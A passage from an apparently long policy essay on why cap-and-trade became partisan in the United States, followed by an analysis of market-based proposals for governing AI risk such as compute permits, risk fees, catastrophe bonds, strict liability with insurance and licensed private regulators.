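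A more specific explanation is that auctioning permits raises revenue for the government, which makes cap-and-trade look like a tax. If so, a bill with free permits should have done better among Republicans. Waxman–Markey partly tested this. Its sponsors replaced the full auction Obama had proposed with mostly free permits, which helped them win over coal-state Democrats but very few Republicans. The test was imperfect because the "tax" label was already in wide use and the share of permits for sale was due to rise over time.

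The recession made any increase in energy prices harder to defend. Unemployment was 9.5 percent in the month of the House vote. Schmalensee and Stavins think the downturn undoubtedly increased polarization, and they compare it with the 1930s, when extremist movements grew on the left and the right. But if the recession had been the main cause, Republican support for cap-and-trade should have grown again once the economy recovered. It had not done so by 2016, when unemployment was below 5 percent. A recession had also begun in July 1990, three months before large majorities in both parties approved the final clean air bill, though that recession was milder and its depth was not yet clear.

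### Organized opposition and the case of Bob Inglis

Businesses were divided over the carbon cap. General Electric and Duke Energy, a large utility, joined a coalition with the Environmental Defense Fund that asked Congress for cap-and-trade. The most effective opposition worked through the Republican party. Starting in 2008, Americans for Prosperity, a group founded with support from the industrialists Charles and David Koch, asked candidates to sign a pledge against any climate law that increased government revenue. The pledge still allowed them to vote for a cap with free permits, or for a carbon tax that paid for cuts in other taxes.

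Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) interviewed Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, and three other former members of Congress for *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*. In the 1990s, when the Democrat Al Gore was vice president, Inglis had dismissed climate change without looking at the science. "All I knew was that Al Gore was for it," he said. His family later changed his mind. He voted against Waxman–Markey, which he considered a large and complicated tax increase, and proposed taxing carbon dioxide and cutting payroll taxes by the same amount.

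In 2010 Inglis lost his primary by a wide margin to a Tea Party conservative. He blames his "heresies" on climate, but he had also voted to rescue the banks in 2008, which angered many of the same voters, so the defeat doesn't show how much his climate views alone hurt him. His case is still evidence against the idea that the right policy design protects a politician, because he had chosen a policy that conservative economists favored and that would not have enlarged the government.

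Inglis's defeat may matter less than the silence of other Republicans. He described speaking to Republicans in Salt Lake City, where polluted air often gets trapped. Nobody asked a question afterward, but several people told him privately that they agreed. He thought they feared one loud critic in the audience. If such fear is common, organized opponents can succeed by making public agreement seem dangerous, without persuading most Republicans.

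### Doubt about the problem

Many Republicans may have opposed the bill because they did not believe that people are warming the planet, and so saw no reason to pay for a remedy, however efficient. If so, Republicans who accept the science should support action, and a carbon market should be no more popular among skeptics than any other policy.

Skepticism about climate change was less common among Republican voters than the votes in Congress would suggest. Van Boven and colleagues surveyed about 1,060 Americans in 2014 and again in 2016, asking whether climate change was happening, whether humans were largely responsible, whether it threatened people and whether cutting emissions would reduce it. They counted anyone whose average answer was on the "agree" side of neutral as a believer. By this lenient test, 70 percent of Republicans were believers in 2014 and 63 percent in 2016, compared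 with 93 and 89 percent of Democrats. A larger national election survey in 2016 also found that 69 percent of Republicans thought global warming had probably been happening.

*Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* found that, in eight countries, politicians on the left and right disagreed more about the human role in warming than citizens did. The politicians' views on climate policy were also closely tied to their beliefs about the science. This supports the explanation that doubt about the science led to opposition to climate policy, at least among politicians. But the opposition could also have come first, because a politician who dislikes climate policy has a motive to doubt the science.

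### What happened in the states

Republican governors helped start the country's first carbon markets. George Pataki of New York proposed the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, in which northeastern states cap carbon dioxide from power plants and auction the permits. Arnold Schwarzenegger signed the 2006 law that led to California's carbon market. Later state decisions help explain how cap-and-trade became partisan, because circumstances varied more among the states than in Congress.

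California's program needed an extension in 2017. Governor Jerry Brown, a Democrat, wanted a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which would protect the permit auctions from the charge that they were an illegal tax. He got it with eight Republican votes, seven in the Assembly and one in the Senate. The bill received 55 votes in the Assembly, one more than the two-thirds majority required, so it could not have reached that threshold without Republicans. The eight were about a fifth of the party's state legislators, a much larger share than had supported Waxman–Markey in Congress.

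Republicans in California and Washington faced different alternatives to cap-and-trade, which helps explain why they treated it differently. California law already required emissions to fall to 40 percent below their 1990 level by 2030, and without the market, state regulators would have had to rely on direct rules. Chad Mayes, the Assembly's Republican leader, argued that trading was the cheaper way to reach a target the state was going to pursue anyway. The oil industry and the state's Chamber of Commerce agreed with him. The deal also extended a tax break for manufacturers and suspended a fire prevention fee that many rural landowners resented. In Washington in 2009, most Republicans thought they could defeat climate regulation altogether, so they had little reason to accept a cheaper version.

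Party activists called for Mayes to resign, and by the end of August he had lost the leadership. He left the party in 2019 and won reelection the next year as an independent. Voting for cap-and-trade was evidently riskier for him because he had led others to do the same. Heath Flora, another of the seven, kept his seat, and the Assembly's Republicans made him their leader in 2025.

Washington State's cap-and-trade program began in 2023 and sells many of its permits. Critics blamed it for high gasoline prices, but in November 2024 about 62 percent of voters rejected an initiative to repeal it. Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate, won about 57 percent in the state, so the program was somewhat more popular than the Democratic Party, which had created it. The program's defenders also spent far more than its critics, and they could point to road, ferry and transit projects that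 would lose funding if voters repealed it.

The same voters had rejected a carbon tax in 2016, about 59 percent to 41, and a carbon fee in 2018, about 57 to 43. The 2016 tax would have returned its revenue through cuts in other taxes, the design Inglis had favored. It did not attract enough conservatives to make up for opposition on the left, including from the state Democratic party, which wanted money for clean energy and poorer communities. Voters may also find it easier to keep a program than to adopt one, so the results do not prove that they prefer permits to taxes.

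More recent decisions have mostly followed party control, though cost has also influenced them. In September 2025 California's Democratic legislature extended its market to 2045 and renamed it "cap-and-invest", which draws attention to how the revenue is spent. Virginia left the northeastern market under a Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, but his Democratic successor, Abigail Spanberger, who took office in January 2026, promised to rejoin. In Pennsylvania, however, a Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed in November 2025 to drop the state's plan to join to end a long budget dispute with Republicans.

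The clearest evidence that auctions matter also comes from Pennsylvania. A state court ruled in 2023 that joining the market by regulation was unconstitutional because the auctions amounted to a tax, which only the legislature could impose. A California appeals court ruled in 2017 that that state's auctions were not a tax. A program that gave away all its permits would have been much less vulnerable to such a lawsuit.

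### Disliking the remedy and doubting the problem

Politicians' opinions of a policy could shape their beliefs about the problem it addresses, rather than the reverse. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike its usual solution. They ran four studies, some correlational and some experimental, with three on environmental science and one on crime.

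In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that an international panel of scientists expected temperatures to rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit during the century and attributed climate change to people. Some read this alongside a proposal for restrictive regulation, and others alongside a proposal for the United States to profit by leading the world in green technology.

Press accounts of the result give different figures because they use different measures. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, an announcement from the researchers' university, reports that 22 percent of Republicans who read about regulation and 55 percent of those who read about the free market expected temperatures to rise at least as much as the statement said. In a Bangor Daily News column, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports that 17 and 64 percent, respectively, agreed with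 the panel. On both measures, the proposed remedy made a large difference to Republicans and none to Democrats, about 80 percent of whom agreed with the panel either way.

The samples were small, with between 120 and 188 participants in each experiment, according to Duke Today. If half of a group of 120 were Republicans, about 30 Republicans would have read each version, and the 33-point gap in the university's figures would have a margin of error of about 23 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from about 10 to 56 points.

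The experiment is also weaker evidence for market-based instruments than it is usually said to be. According to Duke Today, the proposal that put Republicans off "emphasized a tax on carbon emissions" or another form of government regulation, but a carbon tax is itself a market-based instrument. The "free market" proposal contained neither a carbon price nor a limit on emissions, and it offered Americans a chance to make money rather than a burden to accept. Republicans may have been reacting to the size of government, the cost or the word "tax", and the experiment was not designed in a way that could separate these reasons. A real cap-and-trade bill resembles the regulation proposal at least as much as the free-market one, because it imposes a legal limit and raises prices.

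The other studies make it less likely that the result was peculiar to climate politics. In one study of only Republicans, those most committed to free markets were more willing to accept an American Lung Association warning about air pollution when the remedy suited their beliefs. Liberals who favored gun control showed a similar pattern on crime, playing down violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

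The climate experiment apparently still lacks a direct replication. Rode and Ditto describe a related 2017 experiment by Dixon, Hmielowski and Ma, which also found that free-market solutions were especially persuasive to conservatives. Other attempts to present climate action in conservative terms have held up less well. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, covers an experiment that Rode and Ditto had counted among the promising ones, which appealed to conservative moral values. In 2026 other researchers repeated it in two preregistered studies, and the appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. Those studies tested moral language, not solution aversion, but their findings are a reason to be careful with a striking result from a small sample.

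A 33-point gap would also be extraordinarily large for this field. Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises climate campaigners, summarizes two research reviews in which the average message changed the mind of one person in 43, or slightly more than 2 percent. The group still considers free-market policies and conservative messengers among the more promising ways to reach conservatives.

### Tax, offset and other names

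In an experiment that David Hardisty and colleagues published in 2010, people considered paying extra for products such as airline tickets to cover the cost of the products' carbon emissions. The charge was the same in amount and purpose, but some people saw it called a "carbon tax" and others a "carbon offset". Rode and Ditto report that people were more willing to support the charge when it was called an offset, and that this label eliminated the difference in support between the parties. Hardisty later found that Republicans were especially averse to policies described as taxes on consumers.

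These results help explain why opponents of Waxman–Markey worked so hard to replace "trade" with "tax". They also show a limit of relabeling, since a bill's sponsors do not control what others call it. Aklin and Urpelainen found that support for a clean energy policy rose when people heard about its benefits, but rose less when they also heard about its costs. Voters in a campaign hear several descriptions of a bill, including some from its opponents, while people in a survey experiment usually hear only one.

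Binder, Childers and Johnson found that changing the wording of a policy on carbon emissions affected answers in a survey experiment, but they did not find the same effect on votes in a field experiment. In other surveys, presenting a policy as a way to reduce air pollution or make the energy supply more secure, without mentioning climate, has increased Republican support. That finding fits the explanation based on doubt about climate change, because this framing gives skeptics a reason to support the policy that they already accept.

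### Who proposes the policy

A party's endorsement can affect people's support for a policy more than what the policy does. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave liberal and conservative students a plan for either generous or strict welfare benefits and told them that 95 percent of one party's House members supported it. Liberals preferred whichever plan Democrats backed, and conservatives whichever plan Republicans backed, regardless of how generous it was.

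Van Boven and colleagues applied this design to carbon pricing in their 2014 survey. Some respondents read about a cap-and-trade program, and others about a carbon tax whose revenue would pay for cuts in other taxes. The researchers also randomly varied which House party proposed the policy and which opposed it. Respondents rated their support from −3 to +3. The averages below combine the two policies.

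| Respondents | Democrats propose, Republicans oppose | Republicans propose, Democrats oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Republicans | −0.07 | 0.67 |
| Difference between the parties | 1.52 | 0.18 |

When Republicans proposed the policy, the gap between the parties almost disappeared, partly because Democrats still supported it, though less strongly. The choice between a carbon tax and cap-and-trade mattered less than which party proposed it. Support averaged 0.89 for the tax and 0.56 for cap-and-trade, and members of both parties preferred the tax by about the same amount. Either the promise of lower taxes elsewhere had made up for the unpopularity of the word "tax", or by 2014 cap-and-trade had a worse reputation than the tax it was meant to replace.

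A proposal's party also affected whether people were willing to act in support of it. Thirty percent of Republicans agreed to email their representative in support of a Republican proposal, and 22 percent in support of a Democratic one. Among Democrats, 43 percent agreed to do so for a Democratic proposal and 30 percent for a Republican one. Yet 86 percent of respondents thought a good citizen should give more weight to a policy's content than to the parties' positions.

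Respondents also exaggerated how partisan others were. They guessed that Republicans would rate a Democratic proposal at −0.82, when Republicans were almost neutral. Van Boven and colleagues think such mistakes reinforce themselves, because people who expect their own side to reject a policy become less willing to support it. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, but this experiment did not vary what people believed about others, so it cannot establish the cause.

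Other experiments have had mixed results. Rode and Ditto report that most studies of specific policies found similar effects, though in one the effect on Republicans was weaker. General messages about climate change were not reliably more persuasive when they came from a Republican, and some made Republicans more skeptical. Jack Zhou found no significant benefit among Republicans from economic or national security arguments, even when a Republican made them. Rode and Ditto suggest that a party's endorsement may help only when it is for a specific proposal, such as cap-and-trade.

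These findings seem to conflict with solution aversion, which Campbell described to VICE News as "about ideology not about party membership". His experiment cannot fully separate ideology from party, because by 2014 a Republican who read about a carbon tax could guess which party usually wanted one. Van Boven and colleagues could separate party from policy content, but both of their policies put a price on carbon, so they did not test whether Republicans would have accepted a prescriptive rule just as readily if their own party had proposed it.

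The experiments make George H. W. Bush's sponsorship of the acid rain law look more important, since Republican support for two quite different policies rose when Republicans proposed them. But the results apply only loosely to 1990. Voters then were less hostile to the other party, and the people who passed the law were legislators, who had reelection to consider. Tim Wirth, another of the former members Van Boven and colleagues interviewed, said that his fellow members voted "based on where their constituents are". The experiments also did not test what happens when leaders of both parties want a bill to pass, as they did in 1990.

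## Market-based proposals for AI risk

The party-cue experiments tested carbon prices, which economists had studied for decades. Proposals to put a price on AI risk are much newer. Whether both parties could accept such a price matters only if the price would make a disaster less likely.

The economic argument resembles the one about power plants. A company that trains a powerful AI model keeps the profits, but other people bear most of the harm if the model helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developers' control. The company therefore takes more risk than it would if it had to pay for all of that harm. But no instrument can measure a model's danger the way a smokestack monitor measures sulfur dioxide, so the proposals price other things, such as the computing power used to train a model, an estimate of its risk, the harm it has already done or an inspector's services.

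### Permits for computing power

A large model learns from data through arithmetic operations on thousands of specialized chips. The total number of operations is its training compute, which a regulator can work out from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For example, 25,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 percent of that speed, together do 10^19 a second and reach 10^26 in about 116 days.

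A government could cap the total number of operations that companies may use for training each year and require one permit for every 10^24 operations. The company in the example would need 100 permits. If it had only 80, it would have to buy 20 more, stop early or pay a fine. The data center's records would show how many operations the company used, as a smokestack monitor shows how much sulfur dioxide a power plant emits.

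*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes "Plan A", a proposal by Larsen and colleagues to cap the production of computing hardware and robots. Countries would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and auction permits to build there, which companies could then trade. The government would pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Companies would have to pay before they built anything, so the charge would be harder to avoid than a tax on machines they already owned, especially if inspectors watched the zones closely.

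*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes an annual cap on the operations that companies use to run finished models for consumers. It leaves training uncapped, calling a cap there "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". The proposal aims to make AI more efficient and sustainable, so it does little about a model that is dangerous before anyone sells it.

Governments could also limit the computing power that companies use for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours and the purpose, so that outsiders can check the totals. In their illustration, research to make models more capable takes 66 percent of a company's computing power without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. They intend the logs to verify a slowdown, but a permit market would need the same records.

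### What 10^26 operations can do

The strongest objection to compute permits is that developers keep improving their training methods, so the same number of operations produces a better model every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency rises about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

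At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations can achieve after one year what originally took 6 × 10^26, and after two years what originally took 36 times as many, or 3.6 × 10^27. To hold companies to the original level of capability, a government would by then have to cut the limit for each training run to one thirty-sixth of 10^26 operations. The table also shows a slower and a faster rate. Its last column gives the number of chips the company in the example would need to reach the original capability in the same 116 days.

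| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^26 operations are worth after two years | Limit that would hold capability constant | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2,800 |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 700 |
| 10-fold | 10^28 | 10^24 | 250 |

Inspectors can find 25,000 chips much more easily than 700. A ton of sulfur dioxide, by contrast, did about as much damage in 2005 as in 1995.

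The table probably overstates how fast small projects catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, one method makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only a tenth more efficient. A company with 700 chips might therefore gain less than sixfold a year.

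The problem already exists at larger scales. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released data from the company on December 4. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

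His colleague Sam McCandlish said in a statement that a rule applying only above 10^26 operations can miss capable models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called that number a starting point when it supported California's 2025 law on advanced AI, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 instead. If methods become six times more efficient each year, they would cancel that tenfold reduction in about 15 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, but McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, which makes his warning more believable.

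Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. It does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks such as writing code. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while o3 scored 149. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may bring risks of its own.

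Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do and whether it can evade monitoring with measures of how much AI contributes to building new AI. These measures track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but nobody can divide them into permits. They are also becoming less reliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the testing organization METR that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

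A permit price would make the drift worse, because developers who had to pay for each operation would look for ways to produce the same capability with fewer operations. Utilities that had to pay for each ton of sulfur dioxide likewise looked for ways to produce electricity with less of it, which was the purpose of the law. *AI Cap-and-Trade* treats this kind of efficiency as the goal, but it is a defect when the aim is to reduce catastrophic risk, because the danger comes from the capability.

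Supporters of compute limits have two replies. One came up on the forum LessWrong the day after Kaplan's post. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), by an anonymous user, argued that the disclosure was bad news for Plan A, which relied on monitoring every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, answered that "most" Claude models does not mean the strongest ones. If a dangerous model took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods are three times as efficient, it still takes 10^26, which few organizations can afford. This is a fair point about 2026, but with efficiency improving sixfold a year, it will hold for only a limited time.

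The better reply is to limit the computing power used for research, which developers need to discover more efficient methods. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is research labor and K is the computing power available for experiments. If a company cut K from 66 percent of its computing power to 20, as in Dean and Larsen's illustration, and L stayed the same, progress would slow by about 42 percent. But AI systems now supply some of the labor, and if L grew 2.7-fold, progress would return to its old speed. A research cap would therefore slow efficiency gains but not end them.

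### A fee or a bond

A government could instead tax training. Trout (2024) proposes a version in which the government insures against disasters that private insurers can't cover. Developers would pay a fee for each training run of a model above a certain size, and the fee would rise with "effective compute", the number of operations adjusted for improvements in training methods. If methods improved sixfold a year, then after two years the fee for a run of 10^26 operations would be based on 3.6 × 10^27 operations.

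Charging for effective compute solves the drift in theory, but the agency would have to know how efficient each company's methods were, and developers usually keep even their raw compute figures secret from competitors. If the fee depended only on effective compute, two companies with equally capable models would pay the same even if one had spent far more on safety, whereas a utility that installed a scrubber needed fewer allowances.

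The agency would also have to choose the rate before anyone knew the risk. If a training run has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, the right fee is $1 billion. If the chance is one in a million, the right fee is $10 million. Experts' estimates of the danger of advanced AI differ by more than this factor of 100. Trout's scheme would pair the fee with research on safety and on modeling the risks, so the estimates could improve. Companies now pay nothing extra for risky training, so even a rough fee would discourage some of it.

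Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes, would let investors estimate the risk from AI. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it as collateral, and the AI developer pays them a regular fee called a coupon. If a disaster meets the conditions in the contract, the collateral goes toward the losses and the investors don't get it back. Governments could require developers to have a minimum amount of coverage to get a license.

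Suppose investors put up $500 million and see a 1 percent chance each year of losing it all. They will want at least $5 million a year on top of ordinary interest. If the developer persuades them that it has halved the risk, that minimum falls to $2.5 million. Unlike Trout's fee, the coupon can fall when the developer takes precautions that investors can check.

However, the bond covers only $500 million, so investors have no reason to care whether a disaster would cost that much or a thousand times more. They would also ignore the chance of a disaster so large that money no longer mattered. The developer may become less careful, since investors would pay for part of the damage. The price would still be useful if small and large disasters had the same causes, because a rising coupon would show the public that both had become more likely.

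### Liability with compulsory insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so no one has to price the risk in advance. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under ordinary negligence law, victims must prove that a developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented their injury. New technologies have few well-established precautions, so a company can cause a great deal of harm without owing anything.

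Law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a stricter system in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk he gave in February, the current version would hold developers strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. They would have to carry insurance, with larger policies for models with more dangerous capabilities. Courts would also award punitive damages, which exceed the victims' losses, to account for disasters too large to insure.

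An example with invented numbers shows how the punitive damages would work. A model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that does $100 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. No company could pay for the catastrophe, and there might be no court left to hear the case. So if the smaller accident happens, the court charges for both risks, awarding $1 billion to the victims and $10 billion in punitive damages. The company then expects to pay 1 percent of $11 billion, or $110 million, which equals the total expected harm.

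Courts do most of the measuring in this system, after harm has occurred. The developer pays through premiums and damages. Insurance also fills a gap that damages leave, because a small company facing an $11 billion judgment would go bankrupt, and a company that expects to go bankrupt has less reason to be careful. Weil and Arnold (2025) add in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance in turn probably won't work without liability, since a company that owes nothing for the harm it causes has nothing to insure.

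The most serious objection is that a company can prevent the accidents that warn of a catastrophe without reducing the risk of the catastrophe itself. Suppose the developer in the example adds a filter that cuts the chance of the accident to 0.1 percent and does nothing about the catastrophe. It now expects to pay $11 million, while the catastrophe still costs society $100 million on average. Weil accepts this problem in a forum discussion, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He replies that punitive damages should be heaviest for accidents that a company could have prevented only through measures that also reduce the larger risk, and lighter for those that a simple filter would have stopped.

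That answer is sound in principle, but it asks a jury to decide how an accident relates to a catastrophe that did not happen. Existing law is also far from allowing it. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on a disaster that never occurred. He calls both changes "big asks", so legislatures would probably have to make them.

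Insurers may not want to cover AI risks either. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, companies including AIG and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit coverage of AI systems' mistakes. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never learned to verify customers' precautions.

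Both accounts deal mainly with businesses that use AI. The handful of companies that develop it would be easier to inspect, and a law requiring them to carry insurance could also require them to open their records. Insurers might then improve safety in ways that individual companies would not. The Institute for Law & AI compares them to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighborhood. One homeowner has little reason to protect the house next door, but the insurer would have to pay for both.

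In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues against treating liability as a stopgap until regulation arrives, because liability directly addresses the risks companies impose on others. This argument is persuasive for accidents that leave victims, evidence and a solvent defendant. Liability can deter the worst disasters only by making companies fear having to pay for smaller ones.

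### Regulators that compete for customers

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a market in inspection. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. They first circulated the idea in 2019. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while industry standards leave public decisions to private companies. Under their plan, the government would choose an outcome and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one and could switch to another.

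The main example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of the most advanced models must have a contract with a licensed "red team", a group that tries to make a model do harmful things. A panel of experts would license only teams whose testing gives high confidence that attackers could not use the model to help make toxins. The teams would compete on price and convenience, but all would have to meet the government's safety standard. The teams could fine developers, and the government could suspend or revoke the license of a team that was too lenient.

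This arrangement is market-based only in a loose sense, because it does not put a price on harm. Developers pay for inspection whether or not their models are dangerous. The competition is supposed to produce better testing methods, much as the 1977 scrubber mandate gave manufacturers a guaranteed market.

California has adopted a weak version. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the law, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for removing those that perform badly. Developers may pay these organizations market rates, but the payment can't depend on the results. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone later sues a developer that did, a court may consider the audit but doesn't have to accept it as proof that the developer was careful.

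Earlier drafts offered a larger reward. The March 2025 version gave certified developers civil immunity, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May this had become a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Immunity would have given companies a strong reason to join but would also have removed the price that liability puts on harm.

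The obvious weakness is that companies would choose and pay their own inspectors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this objection to SB 813 and to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. The essay recommends compulsory insurance instead, because an insurer that approves a careless company risks its own money.

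Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that oversight can fail, citing the credit rating agencies that misjudged risky debt before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak oversight that preceded two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They answer that the government would check the regulators' results and could revoke their licenses, that competing regulators would report each other's lapses, and that officials would find five or ten regulators easier to supervise than 1,000 companies.

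These replies work better for ordinary AI products than for the most advanced models. If only a few companies build such models, the government would have to supervise about as many regulators as there are developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market. Checking results is also harder when the harm is rare. A lenient regulator of driverless cars would soon have a bad accident record, but a lenient red team could have a perfect record until someone used a model to make a weapon. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman accept that private governance cannot do what only a government can.

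### Measured against sulfur dioxide

The 1990 program had advantages that its designers could mostly take for granted. The table compares them with three of the AI proposals.

| Condition | Sulfur dioxide | Compute permits | Liability with insurance | Licensed private regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable unit | Tons | Operations, which do more each year | Dollars of harm, known only afterward | Outcomes, often a matter of judgment |
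| Interchangeable units | Nearly, apart from location | No; one large run differs from many small ones | Yes, for harm that money can repair | None to trade |
| Known ways to cut | Cleaner coal and scrubbers | Train less | Some precautions, many unproven | Some precautions, many unproven |
| Monitoring | Continuous, in the smokestack | Company logs and audits | Insurers, then courts | Private inspectors under state supervision |
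| Penalty | $2,000 a ton, without a lawsuit | Possible for missing permits | Damages, up to what company and insurer can pay | Fines; loss of license |
| Authority | The EPA | Several countries, if trade is to be safe | National and state courts | Each country licenses its own |

In 1990 a utility could buy a scrubber or low-sulfur coal and know roughly how much this would cut its sulfur dioxide emissions. An AI developer can use less computing power by training less, but it can't buy equipment that removes 90 percent of a model's danger and leaves its abilities intact. Kaplan writes of "our uncertainties about alignment", the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A price would give companies a financial reason to solve alignment, but they might not solve it before the models become dangerous.

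Monitoring is more promising. Dean and Larsen think companies determined to cheat could defeat their basic logging system, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power and states its plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Governments could also adapt the acid rain program's rule on missing data and assume that any chip without a log was used for training the whole time.

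The sulfur penalty worked because it was automatic and more than three times what utilities expected to pay to remove the last ton. A fine for lacking compute permits could have both features. Liability cannot, because shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth. If a company worth $500 billion caused $100 trillion of harm, it would pay for at most half a percent of the harm. Compulsory insurance would add only the amount of its coverage.

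The lack of a single authority may be the hardest condition to fix. Power plants could not move abroad to escape the EPA, but AI developers can rent chips abroad, and foreign companies can train their own models. Hadfield and Clark suggest that each country license the private regulators it trusts, so that the United States and China would not have to agree on standards. That would help companies that sell in several countries, but it would not protect a country from the risks created by a less careful one. Canada had the same problem with emissions from the Midwest and had to wait for Congress to limit them.

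### Why a cap on the total may miss the disaster

Acid rain does its damage by accumulating. If one plant emits 1,000 tons more and a similar plant nearby emits 1,000 tons less, the lakes downwind receive about the same amount of acid. A cap on total emissions therefore limits the harm, largely regardless of which company holds the allowances.

An AI disaster could come from a single model. Under a hypothetical yearly cap of 10^27 training operations, ten companies could each use 10^26, or one company could buy every permit and use them all for one run, which would probably produce a far more capable model. Trading makes the concentrated outcome more likely, because permits go to whoever will pay most, and the company attempting the largest run may expect the largest profit. This would resemble a hot spot in emissions trading, except that the danger would be concentrated in one model rather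 than one area.

A government could prevent this by limiting the size of any single training run, and perhaps by requiring safety tests before a company goes further. These prescriptive rules would protect the public from the largest runs, much as the older health limits protected people near power plants no matter how many allowances the owner held. The permit market would then only divide up the training that the rules still allowed.

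Banking permits would need a limit too. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, a permit saved for two years would allow 36 times as much capability as when the government issued it. Permits would have to expire quickly, so companies would lose the flexibility that encouraged utilities to cut emissions early.

Ten smaller training runs are not necessarily safe either. If each of ten developers has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. Nine careful companies cannot offset a disaster at the tenth the way nine clean power plants can offset a dirty one.

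Shared liability would give careful AI companies a reason to watch careless ones. A 2025 proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs would make all leading developers pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused. They might then share safety methods or form a mutual insurance company, as many large, competing American law firms have done. This would be somewhat unfair, since companies would pay for mistakes they didn't make. The companies would also need legal permission to cooperate so closely, and they might use it to keep out new competitors.

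### Weitzman on prices and quantities

If regulators knew every cost and benefit, they could reach the same result by setting a price, through a tax, or a quantity, through cap-and-trade. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which works better when they are unsure what it will cost companies to cut back. For costs and benefits that change steadily with each unit cut, his answer is:

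Δ = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

- Δ is the average gain to society from setting a price instead of a quantity. If it is negative, the quantity is better.
- σ² is the variance of the cost of cutting one more unit, a measure of how far that cost may differ from the forecast.
- c is how much the cost of one more unit rises with each unit cut.
- b is how much the benefit of one more unit falls with each unit cut.

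Only the comparison between b and c decides which policy wins. Uncertainty, σ², determines how much the choice matters.

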